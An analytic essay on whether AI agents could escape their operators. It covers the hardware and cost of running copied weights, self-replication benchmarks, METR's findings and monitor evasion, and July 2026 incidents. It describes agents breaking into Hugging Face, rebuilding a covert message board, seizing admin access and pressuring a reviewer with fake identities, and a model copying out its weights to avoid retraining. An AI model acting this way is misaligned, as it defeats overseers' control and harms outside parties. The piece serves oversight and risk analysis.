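A scaffold or a contract is a file, so a copy is as useful as the original. A password can also be copied, but it works only while another computer accepts it. Suppose a thief copied a payments company's model, its billing documents and every password its agents had used. The company could cancel the passwords that afternoon, but the thief could still read the documents years later.

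OpenAI's agents similarly lost the use of two Hugging Face credentials in July 2026, after breaking into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes finding Hugging Face credentials, including these two, among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced the two during its own investigation.

Agents can sometimes regain access they have lost. In May, OpenAI's agents began using an internal software service as a message board, and in late June some of them took control of the service. On 5 July OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilding the service erased the board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board and were back on the public internet. Revoking credentials had not removed the skills in their weights,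 and OpenAI had trained some of them while the first board existed, which may be why they found a replacement so quickly.

How much losing an account matters depends on who granted it. Only the payments company can let an agent refund the company's customers, but an agent that has left has little use for that permission. Many companies offer cloud hosting or bank accounts, which are useful almost anywhere, but any of them can refuse a customer or close an account later.

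Rented computing power also depends on permission, because the host can end the rental. Owning the processors would avoid this problem, but the owner would need a building, a lot of electricity and a way to keep the machines from being seized.

### The hardware for one copy

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

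A parameter is one of the learned numbers in the weights. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 1,050 GB. A server with eight processors of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB, which leaves 78 GB, or 7%, for everything else. Storing each number more or less precisely changes the requirement:

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | Fewest 141 GB processors |
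|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | 15 |
| 1 | 1,050 GB | 8 |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 4 |

Storing the numbers less precisely saves hardware but can make the model worse.

The remaining memory limits how much work the server can do at once. While a model runs, it keeps intermediate results for every token in each agent's context. The amount varies a lot with the model's design, but if it is 0.1 MB per token, the remaining 78 GB would hold 780,000 tokens. That is enough for about 15 agents with 50,000 tokens each, but not for one agent with a full context of a million tokens.

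Smaller models need far less computing power. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on two 80 GB processors. Its weights took up about 119 GB, and renting the processors cost $5 to $8 an hour, or $840 to $1,344 a week. Two smaller Qwen models each ran on a single processor that cost $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The agent that earned about $200 a week from blog posts could have paid to run one of these smaller models, but only at prices near the bottom of that range.

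Eight processors would cost $20 to $32 an hour at the price Air and colleagues give for each of their two. More recent processors with 141 GB of memory would probably cost more. A server costs the same whether it runs one agent or 15, so an agent running alone would pay 15 times as much per hour of work as one of 15 sharing the server. A laboratory with plenty of work can keep its servers full, but a rogue copy might have trouble finding enough paying jobs.

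The difference in scale is even larger. At 15 agents per server, matching the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would take 2,000 servers with 16,000 processors, which would cost $1 million to $1.5 million a day to rent. The real figure could be very different because Anthropic's models and machines differ from those in this example, but a single server would clearly run only a tiny fraction of the agents that a laboratory runs.

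One researcher at a laboratory may use more computing power than an escaped copy of an agent could afford. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Renting the two processors to run the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model costs $120 to $192 a day.

The retained share would not reflect most of this loss, because a copy on one server that kept 90% of its success rate might still take months to do what the laboratory's agents did in an hour.

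### From RepliBench to working copies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench in 2025 to measure whether a model could copy itself and keep the copy running. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money, computing power and the model's weights, installing the weights on a new computer, and keeping access to that computer. In one task, a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud company.

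According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep access to the computer it ran on. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, because the tasks were simplified and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected.

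Another RepliBench result looks stronger than it is. Air and colleagues cite the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But this score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)¹⁰

If an agent has a 7% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An agent with plenty of time might be able to keep trying, but not if it loses its account after the first failed identity check.

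Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. An agent on one computer had to break into a second computer that the researchers had made vulnerable, copy a model's weights and scaffold to it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Weights copied | Copy running | Success rate |
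|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 27 | 16 | 33% |

The three Claude models got into the target computer in almost every run, so most of the improvement came from copying and starting the model, which models had struggled to do in the 2025 tests. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. OpenAI's models also improved, from a 0% success rate with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

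However, the Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, which were on their developers' servers, so the researchers gave them the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy. Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it could set up a weaker model on another computer. To continue as Opus 4.6, it would have needed its own weights and probably much more hardware.

Refusals also lowered the number of copies. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. It succeeded in 33% of the remaining runs, which is 15% of all runs. A criminal group with the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

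The Qwen models copied themselves, and some of the copies made further copies. In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a first computer to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Most attempts failed, though. In the main experiment, the 122-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 19% on the first computer to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At a 6% success rate and an hour per attempt, a copy would need about 17 hours on average to produce another, if it could always find a new target that was just as easy.

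Finding targets is probably the hardest part. Few computers on the internet have enough processor memory even for the smaller Qwen models. Air and colleagues did not test this step, because they told the agent which computer to attack and gave that computer suitable processors. They also left out the defences a real company would have. The experiment ended once the copies were running, so it does not show how long they would have lasted after someone noticed the electricity use or the missing computing time.

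The companies now give replication less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model, and Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of protection. But Air and colleagues consider it a central part of loss of control, as does METR, which in 2024 described a threat from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

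### What METR found inside four companies

An agent inside an AI company is already running on processors, so it would not need to find any. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored their agents.

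In a later progress report, METR explained more concretely why the small rogue deployments it thought plausible would not have been highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents' uneven skills fit this judgement. When progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent's software skills might be enough to set up a hidden group of copies, but it would need those weaker skills to keep the group going once people were looking for it.

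METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model would, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors could not read the researcher's notes, but they can read much of a model's reasoning. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately with access to those notes, and that models at the time would have found the monitors very hard to defeat.

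The companies had some control over what METR could publish. They could remove unpublished information or leave the project without public notice. However, METR did not need their approval for the final report, which was unusual. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that were not especially relevant to its conclusions.

METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its reviews since then have each covered a single company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic shared much more unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated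 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review updates the finding about all four companies, which covers models now several generations old.

### Whose computers the agents used in July 2026

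Two incidents in July 2026 help show whether agents that reach outside systems stop depending on their operator's computers.

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 servers and gained administrator access to a connected group of machines. They also used a computer that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and kept files in someone else's account on another service. The agents had therefore obtained several things that OpenAI had not given them, including storage, internet access and computers to run programs on.

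Agents in OpenAI's evaluations sent commands to programs they had left on Hugging Face's servers and collected the results, but the agents themselves were still running at OpenAI. The programs could only carry out commands, so the agents had to decide what to do next. To become independent, the agents would have needed a copy of their weights running elsewhere, and controlling an outside computer is not evidence that they had one.

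OpenAI's shutdown of its container service on 20 July doesn't show whether the outside activity would have continued without OpenAI's computers. The service supplied the virtual computers on which agents carried out their actions during training and evaluation, while the weights ran on separate processors. The break-in at Hugging Face had also mostly taken place a week earlier, from 11 to 13 July.

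Finding and stopping all the models took OpenAI nine more days, even though they were running on computers it controlled. On 20 July it also ended the evaluation that had led to the break-in, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 file stores they had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with the main group of models responsible had stopped. OpenAI ended all training and use of the most heavily involved model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another version from the same group still running and shut that down too.

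The second incident began at AISI five days after the container shutdown. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to accept the code.

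AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment, and they were still using AISI's machines. A security alert on 28 July led staff to the activity, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agents had not set up anything elsewhere that could keep running after the shutdown.

Some of what the agents had made outside outlasted individual runs. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI and GitHub later worked together to remove what was left. A leftover account can do nothing by itself, but it can save the next agent a lot of effort. An agent that kept leaving accounts behind could gradually make it easier for a later one to move outside the firm.

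The time it took to stop the agents depended much more on noticing them than on switching them off. AISI took an hour to stop them after it received an alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, almost two months after the team first saw the activity.

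This record fits METR's judgement from the spring fairly well. The agents' activity continued after partial measures, such as the rebuilding of the message service, but a determined effort ended it. The agents were not a typical rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started the evaluations and knew they were running. They were also trying to pass a test rather than to keep themselves running. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board during the incident came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were trying to keep themselves running might have been much harder to stop.

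### The off switch and the reason to stay

If an agent depends on its firm's computers, the firm can stop it by switching them off, but the agent also has a reason to stay inside the firm and avoid notice. This is part of why Redwood Research thinks a rogue deployment inside a company could be worse than stolen weights.

An invented example shows how strong that reason could be. Suppose 300 of a laboratory's 30,000 agents were secretly working towards a goal of their own, and they could leave only for an outside server that could run 15. If the laboratory took ten days to find the 300, the 15 outside would need 200 days to do the same amount of work, because there would be 20 times fewer of them. Leaving would be the better choice only if the outside agents could run for longer than that or find more processors.

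In July the agents did use OpenAI's internal resources. OpenAI found that the message board let them pool computing power from evaluations that were supposed to be separate. After the Hugging Face break-in, from 13 to 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Some had stopped their assigned tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

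That does not show that they wanted to stay, because most of their activity still served the evaluation, which was at OpenAI. METR's spring assessment found that agents often overstepped their instructions or deceived people to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Air and colleagues note that AISI had not seen any model spontaneously try to copy itself during AISI's evaluations.

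An agent could also lose its reason to stay if the firm is about to change it. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled setting, the model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The model was old and the situation was artificial, but an agent that expects to lose its resources anyway gives up less by leaving.

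Switching agents off also disrupts the firm's own work. Agents at OpenAI were already running for more hours than its researchers worked, so stopping all of them would have halted a large part of its research. Restricting a single model is less disruptive. OpenAI limited work on its Astra model on 7 August, and in the following week the number of processors assigned to models of that class fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If a firm suspected all its models at once, it would have no substitute, and its managers might wait for stronger evidence before acting.

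An agent's dependence on the firm's accounts and computers probably helps the firm more than the agent, as long as the firm watches closely and is willing to accept an interruption. The agents of July 2026 lost their accounts, their virtual computers and finally the processors that ran them, even after gaining administrator access. If the firm watches less closely, this dependence helps it less, because the agent has time to gather accounts or computers elsewhere. The firm also cannot switch off a copy that is already running outside. Someone would have to find the copy and persuade its host to stop it, then repeat this for every other host.

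The order in which a firm withdraws an agent's access therefore matters. If the firm cuts off the agent's accounts while the weights are still within reach, the agent has a reason to leave and a way to do it. In July, OpenAI shut down the container service first and reported the weights locked down three days later. It has since moved the affected models into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.
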